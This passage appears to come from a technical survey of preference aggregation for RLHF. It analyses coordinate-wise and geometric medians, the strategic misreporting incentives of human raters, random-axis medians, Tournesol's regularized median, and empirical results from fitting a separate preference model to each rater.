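Even without any symmetry, the median is at most one standard deviation from the mean. Huang and colleagues prove that when a rule fits a single constant to people's numbers, the median's average squared error is at most twice the mean's. The mean's average squared error is the variance σ², and the median's is σ² plus the square of the gap between the two, so the squared gap is at most σ². In the 60/40 example, the gap is 0.44 and the standard deviation is about 0.54. The gap comes arbitrarily close to one standard deviation when just over half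 of the raters have a weight slightly above zero and the rest have a weight of −1.

This limit doesn't depend on k, so it can't stand in for a term that shrinks with more raters.

On a box, a gap between the median and mean weights on a feature does no harm unless they have opposite signs. If 60% of raters had a weight of 0.1 and 40% had a weight of 1, the median would be 0.1 and the mean 0.46, but the policy would still be optimal because both are positive. When the signs differ, the loss on that feature is twice the size of the mean weight, which is less than twice the gap. The most important assumption in practice is therefore that people on the losing side of a majority vote don't care much more than those on the winning side.

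### When raters exaggerate

Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the welfare bound also holds if raters follow a weakly dominant strategy, one that is never worse for the rater than any alternative, whatever the other raters do. They argue that such a strategy keeps the sign of every weight but may exaggerate its size. Exaggeration can't lower welfare, they say, because it only makes the sign easier to detect.

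The last step is wrong. Consider one feature, three raters with true weights of 0.3, 0.9 and −2, and intervals with a half-width of 0.5 around exact estimates.

| | All honest | Rater 1 answers as if the weight were 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's interval | (−0.2, 0.8) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| Rater 2's interval | (0.4, 1.4) | (0.4, 1.4) |
| Rater 3's interval | (−2.5, −1.5) | (−2.5, −1.5) |
| Interval of medians | (−0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 1.4) |
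| Policy | 0 | 1 |
| Average welfare | 0 | −0.27 |
| Suboptimality | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The average weight is −0.27, so the best policy is −1. As before, exaggeration removes the uncertainty about the sign of the median and moves the learner from 0 to 1, which here is the worst policy. The learner correctly identifies the sign of the median, but welfare depends on the sign of the mean. If rater 3's weight were −0.5, the average would be 0.23, and the same exaggeration would reduce the suboptimality from 0.23 to zero.

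With interval confidence sets, a version of this bound holds even though the argument for it is wrong. Suppose k is odd, no rater has a weight of zero, and every rater reports weights that have the same signs as the true ones and are at least as far from zero. Then the reported median on each feature also has the same sign as the true median and is at least as far from zero. If the intervals contain the reported weights, only two kinds of loss are possible on a feature.

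- The learner follows the sign of the median and the mean has the opposite sign. The loss is less than twice the gap between them.
- The learner stays at 0. Then the reported median is within 2hⱼ of zero, so the true median is too, and the loss is at most 2hⱼ plus the gap.

The loss on each feature is therefore at most twice the gap plus 2hⱼ, with or without exaggeration. In the three-rater example the gap is 0.57, so a loss of 0.53 is well within the limit. If the population meets the symmetry conditions, the gap shrinks like σ/√k, and the bound has the form that Kleine Buening and colleagues intended, without the factor k and with uniform coverage. If the population doesn't meet them, the stated bound fails even when every rater is honest.

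It is less clear that raters have a weakly dominant strategy. With one feature and intervals, the largest permitted weight with the right sign is weakly dominant, because pushing the interval further in the preferred direction never hurts. With several features, the length of a weight vector is capped, so exaggerating one weight leaves less room for the others, and the best way to divide it depends on where the other raters are split.

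With ellipsoids, a rater's best report can also depend on the situation. In the earlier example where a rater's false report let another rater supply both weights of the median, the liar gained by pretending to be almost indifferent to a feature and would have gained nothing by exaggerating. A rater who can't tell which situation applies has no single best report, so a guarantee for raters who follow a weakly dominant strategy doesn't apply to anyone.

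## The geometric median in place of the coordinate-wise median

The coordinate-wise median handles one feature at a time, so it can produce a policy that every rater dislikes, as it did for the raters with weights (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). The geometric median, another way to extend the median beyond one dimension, treats each rater's vector as a whole. For these raters it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which leads to (1, 1, 1), the policy they would all prefer. The algorithm and theorems of Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the coordinate-wise median, so none of their guarantees carry over to the geometric median.

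### One unit of pull per rater

The geometric median of θ₁, …, θₖ is the point g with the smallest total straight-line distance to them,

‖g − θ₁‖ + … + ‖g − θₖ‖.

With one feature, this is the ordinary median. With more, the point is unique unless all the vectors lie on one line.

If every rater pulls g towards their own vector with one unit of force, whatever the distance, the geometric median is the point where these forces cancel. A rater whose vector coincides with g can supply any force up to one unit. Under averaging, the force grows with distance, so a rater can put the average anywhere by reporting a sufficiently distant vector.

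El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, adapt an older result from statistics to bound the effect of a colluding minority. Suppose T raters are honest, S others collude, and R is the distance from the honest raters' geometric median to the furthest honest vector. Whatever the colluders report, the overall median stays within

R / √(1 − S²/T²)

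of the honest one. With ten honest raters and one liar, this is about 1.005R, and with nine liars it is about 2.3R.

The cap on each rater's influence also limits how much strong preferences count. In the running example, with weights (4, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, 1), the geometric median is about (−0.88, 1.09). The policy is therefore (−1, 1) and welfare is 0, as under the coordinate-wise median. The geometric median also does not remove the lasting welfare loss in skewed populations, since the two medians are the same when there is only one feature.

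### Axes, units and unanimous preferences

The coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), whose coordinate-wise median is (1, 1). If we rotate the three points by 45 degrees, take the coordinate-wise median and rotate the result back, we get (1.5, 1.5). The geometric median is about (1.21, 1.21) either way, because rotation leaves distances unchanged.

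The geometric median depends on the units of the features. Suppose three raters have weights (1, 0.5), (−3, −1) and (5, −1). Their geometric median is (1, 0.5), so on a box the learner raises both features. Measuring the second feature in units three times as large triples everyone's weight on it. The geometric median then becomes about (1, −0.69), and the learner lowers the second feature, although nobody's preferences have changed. The coordinate-wise median avoids this problem because rescaling a feature rescales its median weight by the same factor.

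The geometric median always lies in the convex hull of the reports, which is the set of all their weighted averages, but the coordinate-wise median can fall outside it. If the geometric median lay outside, the forces towards the reports would all pull partly in the same direction and couldn't cancel. For the reports (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the zero vector would be useless if the three people were dividing a budget, since the shares have to add up to 1.

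In RLHF, the convex hull matters because rewards are linear. If every rater prefers policy z to policy z′, then ⟨θᵢ, z − z′⟩ is positive for every rater's weight vector θᵢ, and so it is positive for every weighted average of those vectors. The geometric median is such an average, so a learner that optimizes the geometric median of known weight vectors never picks a policy when all raters prefer another available one.

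### What a user can gain in distance

El-Mhamdi and colleagues study users who want the output to land close to their own vector. One user has a target t and may report any vector s, while V others report the vectors θ. A rule is α-strategyproof if, for all θ, t and s,

‖rule(t, θ) − t‖ ≤ (1 + α) · ‖rule(s, θ) − t‖.

So lying can shrink the distance to the target by a factor of at most 1 + α, and α = 0 means exact strategyproofness. This bound is a ratio of distances, whereas the ε in Kleine Buening et al. is a difference in reward.

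The geometric median can fail this test with only three users. Suppose one user's vector is extremely far to the right and so always pulls g to the right. Three unit forces cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart, so while all three users pull at full strength, g lies on a fixed line through the second user's vector. If the third user reports honestly, g is the point on this line from which the direction to their target makes a 60-degree angle with the line. By reporting a vector further along, they can move g to the point on the line nearest their target, which reduces the distance by a factor of almost 2/√3, or about 1.15.

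With more users, no finite α works for every arrangement. The user can move g to any point where the others' combined pull is at most one unit, by reporting that point. El-Mhamdi and colleagues place the others at (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1), with many users at each position. Moving g along the x-axis barely changes the directions of the others' pulls, but moving it along the y-axis changes them a lot. The reachable points therefore form a flat ellipse, about X² times as long as it is wide.

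An honest report puts g at the point on the ellipse's edge where the user's pull points straight at the target. The best reachable point is the one nearest the target, where the line to the target is perpendicular to the edge. These two points are the same on a circle but can be far apart on a flat ellipse. For a target just outside the edge, the gain from misreporting approaches a factor of (1 + X²)/(2X), which is about 5 when X = 10.

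The lie that benefits a user moves their report closer to the line along which the others disagree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which each lie makes the reports flatter and gives the next user more reason to lie. However, they expect strong incentives to be rare in practice, because a large gain requires a target in a very particular place.

### The guarantee for large groups

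Their positive result assumes that the other users' vectors are independent draws from one distribution. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected distance to a random user, taken at the distribution's geometric median. Define

SKEW(H) = max ‖u‖ · ‖Hu‖ / (uᵀHu) − 1,

where the maximum runs over all nonzero vectors u. The fraction is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between u and Hu, so SKEW measures how far H can turn a vector. The theorem states that the geometric median is asymptotically SKEW(H)-strategyproof. For any small margin and any small failure probability, once there are enough users, the others' vectors will almost certainly be such that no target and no lie yields a factor above 1 + SKEW(H) plus the margin.

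Let Λ be the ratio of H's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that SKEW(H) lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1. SKEW(H) equals the lower bound in every dimension, by the Kantorovich inequality. The maximum gain is therefore a factor of 1 when Λ = 1, 1.25 when Λ = 4, and about 5 when Λ = 100. A population spread equally in all directions has Λ = 1, so the rule is asymptotically strategyproof for it.

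The theorem requires at least five dimensions, a finite average vector length, and a smooth density on a convex open region that contains all the users. The proof requires that no user's vector lie close to the median, because the distance function has a kink at each user's vector. Random vectors are sparse enough for this in five or more dimensions. Thousands of features would easily meet the dimension requirement, but a population of a few groups with identical weights would violate the smoothness condition.

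A factor of 5 can also be a tiny gain in absolute distance. With V other users, the set of points to which one user can move the median shrinks in proportion to 1/V. If a user's target is far from the median, the median stays far from it whatever they report, so the ratio of the distances under honest and strategic reporting is close to 1. Only a user whose target is already very close to the median can cut the distance by a large factor.

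The gain also depends on which dimensions a user cares about. Suppose the user wants to minimize ‖S(g − t)‖ for some matrix S. If H has eigenvalues 1 and 9, the ordinary limit is a factor of about 1.67. For a user who cares three times as much about the first dimension, where opinions are more polarized, the limit rises to about 4.56.

To counter this, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a skewed geometric median, which multiplies all reports by a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median and then undoes the multiplication. With H computed for the skewed rule, α becomes SKEW(S⁻¹HS⁻¹), which is zero when H is proportional to S². (The printed theorem has H equal to S^(1/2), but its formula and the following example require S².) Whether a suitable Σ always exists, and how to compute it, remains open. Raters with different priorities may also need different matrices, but the learner can use only one.

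### Raters who care about the policy

An RLHF rater cares about the policy, not the location of the median. This example again uses the raters (1, 0.5), (−3, −1) and (5, −1) in the original units, with each feature ranging from −1 to 1.

| Rater 3's report | Geometric median | Distance from rater 3's true weights | Policy | Rater 3's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −1), the truth | (1, 0.5) | 4.27 | (1, 1) | 4 |
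| (5, −5) | (0.76, −0.22) | 4.31 | (1, −1) | 6 |

Rater 3 gains 50% in utility because the second median weight changes sign, even though the median moves slightly further from their true weights. The guarantee of El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore doesn't limit this kind of gain. Capping the length of the weight vectors wouldn't prevent it either, since reporting (3.6, −3.6), which is no longer than the honest vector, leads to the same policy.

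The coordinate-wise median picks (1, −1) from honest reports because two of the three raters want less of the second feature. In this example, the lie raises average welfare from 0.5 to 1.5, the highest achievable.

A large group of raters offers some protection against lies. One rater's influence on the geometric median shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, so a lie can change the policy only if some median weight is about that close to zero. If the population's geometric median has no zero weights, then with enough raters no single lie will change the policy, but with thousands of features, some median weights are likely to be close to zero. Averaging with a cap on vector length offers the same protection.

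### Choosing the axes at random

Jia's rigidity theorem implies that, for users who care about distance, no deterministic rule can be truthful, avoid favouring particular axes, and keep the geometric median's other basic properties, such as treating all users alike. Randomized rules can avoid this limitation.

*Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, 2026) analyses a rule that rotates all reports by a random angle, takes the coordinate-wise median and rotates the result back. The rule is truthful for every angle, since users can't influence the draw and each angle gives an ordinary coordinate-wise median.

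Rotation can improve the coordinate-wise median. Suppose k users are at (1, 0), k are at (0, 1) and one is at (0, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 2k to the users, while the point (1/2, 1/2) has a total of about 1.41k. After the points are rotated by 45 degrees, the coordinate-wise median does nearly as well as the second point. A fixed rotation wouldn't help in general, because the worst-case points could be rotated to match.

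In the plane, the random rule's expected total distance is at most 4/π (about 1.27) times the minimum, compared with √2 (about 1.41) for the coordinate-wise median. The proof uses city-block distance, the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances.

1. The coordinate-wise median minimizes total city-block distance along its own axes.
2. City-block distance is never shorter than straight-line distance, so the rule's total straight-line distance is at most the total city-block distance from the geometric median.
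3. Averaged over all angles, the city-block length of a vector is 4/π times its straight-line length. The expected total is therefore at most 4/π times the geometric median's total, which is the minimum.

Barak also gives an arrangement that comes arbitrarily close to 4/π. In high dimensions the advantage is smaller and may disappear. The random rule's worst-case ratio is at most 1.55 and at least a value that approaches 1.41, while the fixed-axis median's ratio approaches 1.55. Averaging the outcomes over all rotations would remove the randomness, but the resulting rule would no longer be truthful.

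The benefit of random axes also depends on how the designer adds up distances. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost*, raise each distance to the power p, add the results, and take the p-th root of the sum. Random axes improve the worst-case ratio only for p below 2. At p = 2, the squared lengths along two perpendicular axes always add up to the same total, so no choice of axes is better than another. Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, finds the exact ratio for p between 1 and 2, which is about 1.35 at p = 1.5.

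In RLHF, taking the coordinate-wise median along random axes would remove its strategyproofness guarantee on a box. The proof requires the median to use the same axes as the box, whose edges run along the original features.

The three raters from the last example illustrate this at a rotation of 45 degrees. Up to scale, the rule then computes the sum and difference of each rater's weights, and takes the median of the sums and the median of the differences.

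| | Sum of weights | Second weight minus first |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rater 2, (−3, −1) | −4 | 2 |
| Rater 3, honest, (5, −1) | 4 | −6 |
| Median | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rater 3, lying, (2, −2) | 0 | −4 |
| Median after the lie | 0 | −0.5 |

The honest medians correspond to the weights (1, 0.5), so the policy is (1, 1). After rater 3 lies, the medians correspond to (0.25, −0.25), the policy is (1, −1), and rater 3 gets 6 instead of 4. Rater 3 benefits from lying even if it has to report before the learner draws the angle. Over all angles, the policy is (1, 1) about 70% of the time if rater 3 is honest and about 28% of the time if it lies, so lying raises its expected utility from about 4.6 to 5.4.

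Another random rule that Chan and colleagues study has the same weakness. With probability 1/2 it returns the average of all reports, and otherwise it returns the report of a randomly chosen user. For users who care about distance, this rule is truthful on average, because a lie that improves the average does at least as much harm when the rule picks the liar's own report. On a box, exaggeration does no such harm. Rater 2's false report of (−10, 2) in the running example still flips the average, and if the rule picks that report, the signs are right, so the policy is too.

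### No guarantee for estimated weights

All of these results assume that the learner sees the reported vectors exactly. There appears to be no published incentive or welfare guarantee for a rule that combines pessimism with the geometric median in RLHF.

The closest work concerns Byzantine participants, who may send arbitrary false data. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines pessimism with a robust estimate of the mean across data sources, and its suboptimality shrinks as the honest sources collect more data. Its learner observes rewards directly instead of inferring them from comparisons. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (2022) uses the geometric median to combine vectors from many agents. Robustness to Byzantine participants limits the damage they can do, but it doesn't imply that a self-interested participant does best by being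 honest.

Adapting the analysis of the coordinate-wise median would be difficult because the geometric median can magnify estimation errors. The geometric median of the four corners of a convex quadrilateral is the point where the diagonals cross, so four raters with weights (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have a geometric median of (0, 0). Suppose the learner estimates the first weights exactly but is off by 0.1 on the second weights, giving (10, 0.9), (10, −0.9), (−10, 1.1) and (−10, −1.1). The geometric median is then (1, 0), so its first weight has moved by ten times the size of the errors in the second weights.

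If the errors were reversed, the median would be (−1, 0). A pessimistic learner that accounts for both possibilities has no basis for choosing whether to raise or lower the first feature. The coordinate-wise median never magnifies errors this way.

In this example Λ is 100 and the magnification is tenfold, which equals √Λ. The magnification grows without limit as the raters' vectors approach a single line. A guarantee for a pessimistic geometric median would therefore need a bound on how polarized the raters are, even if all of them were honest.

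## Rater-by-rater fitting and medians on real preference data

Nobody appears to have published a test of Pessimistic Median of MLEs on human preference data. Studies with other aims give some evidence on how well fitting a separate model for each rater works and how medians behave in practice.

### Separate fits in four domains

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person in four datasets. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose which recipient should get a donation. The third, Moral Machine, is an online survey of trolley problems, in which people choose which of two groups to save. The fourth, Community Alignment, contains over 200,000 judgements of language-model responses by more than 3,000 people in five countries. For this dataset, the researchers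 used a frozen text encoder to turn responses into numbers, reduced the result to 15 interpretable features, and kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 answers.

They then checked how well each person's model predicted answers that they had left out of the fit.

| Dataset | People | Features | Comparisons per person | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 5 | 480 | 87.8% | 0.285 |
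| 412 Food Rescue | 19 | 7 | 45 | 79.5% | 0.447 |
| Community Alignment | 2,387 | 15 | 57 | 74.5% | 0.512 |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 20 | 69 | 60.1% | 1.005 |

Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. A model that always assigns 50% scores 0.693, so the Moral Machine fits do worse than a coin flip on this measure, although they pick the right option more often than not. They too often assign a high probability to the wrong option, which is typical when 20 weights are fitted to 69 answers. Averaging the weights across people would give those with such inflated weights extra influence even if they never lied. A coordinate-wise median limits the effect of inflated weights, but not of weights with the wrong sign.

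Fitting a separate model to each rater works well when there are hundreds of answers and only five features. In the kidney data, 23% of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen, and people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of these. No model of an individual could therefore exceed 93.1% accuracy on the repeats, and the linear model reached 89.9%.

The kidney data also support assuming linear rewards, at least as an approximation. Adding squared features improved the fit for 56 of the 77 people, but a learner that ignored this curvature would lose only about 1% of welfare. In the smaller datasets, the squared features mostly fitted noise and helped only 3 of the 19 people in the food data and 1 of the 200 in Moral Machine.

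Predicting a person's choices is easier than measuring that person's effect on a shared model. Wojtowicz and colleagues split everyone's answers into random halves and calculated from each half how much including one person's data changes every other person's welfare. The two sets of results correlated at 0.90 in the kidney data, but only 0.39 in Community Alignment and 0.08 in Moral Machine.

### The welfare cost of a strategyproof rule

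Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a random dictatorship with equal chances for everyone as their strategyproof rule, not a median. They treated the fitted weights as true and assumed that the model would receive the same queries as the annotators. The rule's welfare fell short of the highest achievable by 15.7% in the kidney data, 26.0% in Community Alignment, 31.0% in the food data and 41.8% in Moral Machine.

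These figures also give an upper bound on the welfare loss from a majority vote on the same queries. Suppose a share p of people prefer the response with the higher average reward, and count the welfare from choosing it as 1 and from choosing the other as −1. A random dictator achieves 2p − 1 on average, a loss of 2 − 2p. A majority vote loses nothing if p is above 1/2. If p is below 1/2, it loses 2, while the random dictator loses more than 1. The majority vote's total loss is therefore at most twice the random dictator's, which gives an upper bound of 52% in Community Alignment. The majority vote's loss could also be zero even when the random dictator's is not, because a random dictator sometimes follows a minority when the majority is right.

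A coordinate-wise median combines the fitted weights separately for each feature, so their signs matter more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether each feature was good or bad but differed on how much it mattered. The median and the mean would then usually have the same sign, and the median would lose little on a box. In Moral Machine and Community Alignment, many features had large groups of people with weights on either side of zero, so the median and the mean could more easily differ in sign. Some of this division may be estimation noise, especially in Moral Machine, where the fits were poorest.

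### When one rater is right

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan, compares a median with other rules in repeated fine-tuning. Each worker reports the probability that the first of two answers is correct. The platform combines the reports, fine-tunes its model on the result, and later learns the correct answer. The platform's regret is the total squared error of the combined reports minus that of the best single worker.

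The median's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. Suppose one of five workers always gives the correct answer a probability of 1, while the other four give it 0.25. The median is 0.25, with a squared error of 0.5625. The best worker has no error, so the regret after T rounds is 0.5625T. More rounds don't reduce the median's error because it ignores the workers' past accuracy. Hao and Duan's proof uses a case like this.

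Their own rule starts all workers with equal weight and, after each round, multiplies a worker's weight by

1 − α · (the worker's average squared error),

where α is a small constant. A worker who believes that an answer is correct with probability q, and reports r, expects a squared error of (r − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest at r = q, so honest reports preserve the most weight. The regret is at most 3√(T ln N/2) for N workers. With five workers, that is 0.12 per round after 500 rounds, but 0.60 after 20 rounds, when the largest possible value is 1.

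Hao and Duan tested the rule by fine-tuning GPT-2 to judge from radio measurements whether a WiFi channel was busy or idle. The data came from about 500,000 transmissions, and the "workers" were simulated radio receivers of varying quality. Each of 20 rounds had 20,000 training items and 5,000 test items. The score was the share of test items that the fine-tuned model got right and the original model got wrong. It left out items where the reverse happened. Accuracy weighting scored highest and the median came second, ahead of several adaptive weighting schemes. Accuracy weighting also beat the median with 5, 15 and 25 workers and with four sizes of GPT-2. Hao and Duan plot the scores but don't list them.

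In a separate simulation with five workers, the best worker's reports were within 0.1 of the truth, and the others' were off by 0.45 to 0.85. A median of these reports would be off by 0.55 to 0.65, which is worse than always answering 0.5. The weighting rule eventually gave the best worker over 90% of the weight.

That result makes sense if one worker knows the answer and most of the others are wrong. But if raters differ in their values, no later observation can show which of them was right, and giving one rater 90% of the weight comes close to dictatorship. An earlier version of the work, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024), used customers' later preferences as the correct answer. This gives more weight to the raters who best predict those preferences. It need not maximize welfare, because a customer's choice does not reveal how much the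 customer cares. The objection to the median still applies to the factual part of a comparison, such as which of two answers about a medicine is correct.

The two rules also assume different motives. Hao and Duan's workers want weight because it brings influence or pay. Their 2024 paper concludes that a median isn't truthful because workers would all report the same value to have an equal chance of being the median. A rater who cares only about the resulting policy has no reason to do this.

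### A regularized median in daily use

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which of the two they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that turns these comparisons into public scores. Like Pessimistic Median of MLEs, the system fits each person's comparisons separately before combining the results. For each contributor, it estimates a score for every video they have compared, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that accepts answers on a scale from −10 to 10.

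For each score, the system also estimates an uncertainty Δ in each direction, which is how far the score can move before the log-likelihood of the contributor's answers falls by 1. In its simplest form, the rule then gives a video the public score m that minimizes

m²/(2L) + the sum over contributors u of w_u · (√(Δ_u² + (x_u − m)²) − Δ_u),

where x_u is contributor u's score for the video and w_u is a voting right between 0 and 1. Without uncertainty, each contributor pulls the public score towards their own with a constant force of w_u, as under an ordinary median. The first term pulls the score towards zero, and a smaller L makes this pull stronger.

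Tournesol's rule gives a contributor less influence on the public score when that contributor's score is more uncertain. If the two scores are one unit apart, an uncertainty of 1 reduces the influence to 71% of its maximum, while an uncertainty of 0.1 leaves more than 99%. A pessimistic learner would instead optimize for the worst case.

Hoang and colleagues prove that adding or removing one contributor changes a video's score by at most L · w_u. The bound holds because, at the minimum, the pull towards zero, m/L, must balance the contributors' combined pull, and no contributor supplies more than w_u. Tournesol sets L to 0.1, so a contributor with a full vote (w_u = 1) can move a score by at most 0.1.

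In practice, Tournesol aims for the 20th percentile instead of the median. This favours videos that nearly everyone rates well over videos that half the contributors love and the other half hate. To get the 20th percentile, downward pulls must be four times as strong as upward ones. (The printed formula swaps the two strengths, which would give the 80th percentile.) A contributor with a full vote can then lower a score by up to 0.1 but raise it by at most 0.025. For a video near zero, that is about 10 points down or 2.5 points up on the website's scale from −100 to 100.

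By 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user, and the average video appeared in about 11. With so little data, the pull towards zero has a large effect. Even if everyone gave a video a score of 1 with no uncertainty, it would take 40 contributors with full votes to bring the public score up to 1.

The limit of 0.1 on individual influence covers only the final step. Before that, the system puts everyone's scores on a common scale, using up to 100 of its most active contributors as a reference, so their answers can change how it scales other people's scores. This scaling step has its own safeguards against individual influence.

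Tournesol must also handle fake accounts, which a theory with a fixed list of k raters leaves out. It bases voting rights on verified email domains and on users vouching for one another. In simulations with hostile users, a small L made the scores more resistant to them, while a larger L made the scores more accurate when most users were trustworthy. Hoang and colleagues did not test whether contributors could gain by misreporting their preferences.

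### Too few comparisons from each rater

The median rule needs far more comparisons per rater than most of these datasets contain. Even the improved welfare bound, which uses a separate interval for each weight, requires at least 25d² comparisons per rater, ignoring constants, to keep the estimation term to 0.1.

| Dataset | Features | Comparisons per person | Minimum under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
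| Kidney allocation | 5 | 480 | 625 |
| 412 Food Rescue | 7 | 45 | 1,225 |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 57 | 5,625 |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 69 | 10,000 |

The bound assumes every feature ranges from −1 to 1, but the datasets use other scales, so only orders of magnitude are comparable. The kidney data come close to the minimum, but Community Alignment falls short by a factor of about 100.

Suppose the two responses in every Community Alignment pair differed by one unit on all 15 features, with random signs. With 57 comparisons, the standard error of each weight would be at least 2/√57, or about 0.26. For the intervals of all 2,387 annotators to contain all 15 of their true weights at once with 95% probability, each interval would have to extend about 4.8 standard errors, or 1.28, to either side.

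The pessimistic rule would then leave a feature at zero unless the median of the estimated weights was more than 1.28 away from zero. A weight of 1.28 means an annotator chooses the preferred response 78% of the time when two responses differ by one unit on that feature alone. Weaker majority preferences would not affect the policy. Recruiting more annotators would widen the intervals slightly. The same 57 comparisons are enough to predict an annotator's choices with 74.5% accuracy, because useful predictions don't require certainty about the sign of every weight.

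### Borrowing from other people's answers

A learner needs fewer comparisons from each person if it learns the features from everyone's answers and only the weights from that person's own. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) train a language model to produce a short list of features while fitting separate weights for each rater, then freeze the features. For a new person, they fit only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression.

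The main experiments used Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, and about 61,000 training comparisons from UltraFeedback. The raters were synthetic, and each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to learn useful features without being given these properties. With 32 learned features and 10 comparisons from each of 500 new raters, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024, did no better than chance when given the same 10 comparisons in their prompts.

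Real people would probably need more than 10 comparisons, because the synthetic raters never made a mistake. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as raters, each reflecting the average preferences of many people. With 50 comparisons for each new "rater", their method matched or beat models with no personal features in most cases. No experiment used the answers of identified individuals.

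For a fixed total number of comparisons, their bound on prediction error is lowest when every comparison comes from a new rater, whereas the median rule needs many comparisons from each rater. Ten comparisons can't determine a rater's 32 weights, so a confidence set for those weights would still be very wide in many directions, even if the predictions were good.

Shared features, like the shared subspace of Zhong and colleagues, let one rater's lie affect everyone's estimates, and taking a median does not prevent this. For example, suppose a policy can set each of two properties, detail and caution, anywhere from −1 to 1. Four raters have weights (1, −0.1) on these properties, and a fifth has (0, 0.3). To save data, the learner describes all five raters with one shared feature, the direction that best fits their weight vectors by least squares. It then takes the median of the raters' weights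 on that feature.

| Rater 5 reports | Shared feature | Policy | Rater 5's true utility | Each other rater's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3), the truth | Detail − 0.10 × caution | (1, −1) | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| (1, 1) | Detail + 0.15 × caution | (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Rater 5 gains by pretending to like detail as well as caution, which makes the shared feature combine the two. The other four still get a positive weight on this feature because they want detail, but the learner now gives them caution too. Rater 5's report has changed what everyone's weights mean. If the learner had taken the median of the original weights, it would have been (1, −0.1) under either report, and rater 5 would have gained nothing by lying.

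This example is much simpler than Barreto and colleagues' model, and the lie is harder in a larger group. With 400 raters instead of four, the smallest false report of this kind that works is ten times as large. Using more shared features would make it harder to tie two properties together, but it wouldn't restore the guarantee. Many different sets of learned features can give the same predictions if the weights change to match, and the coordinate-wise median depends on which set the training produces. The box assumption would also have to hold for that set.

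A designer could close this route by learning the features from one group of people, freezing them, and taking the median over a different group. The second group's answers could then not change the features, but the first group would still influence everyone else. Features from an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, might be a poor substitute. When Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to such features, the predictions were no better than those of a single reward model for everyone.
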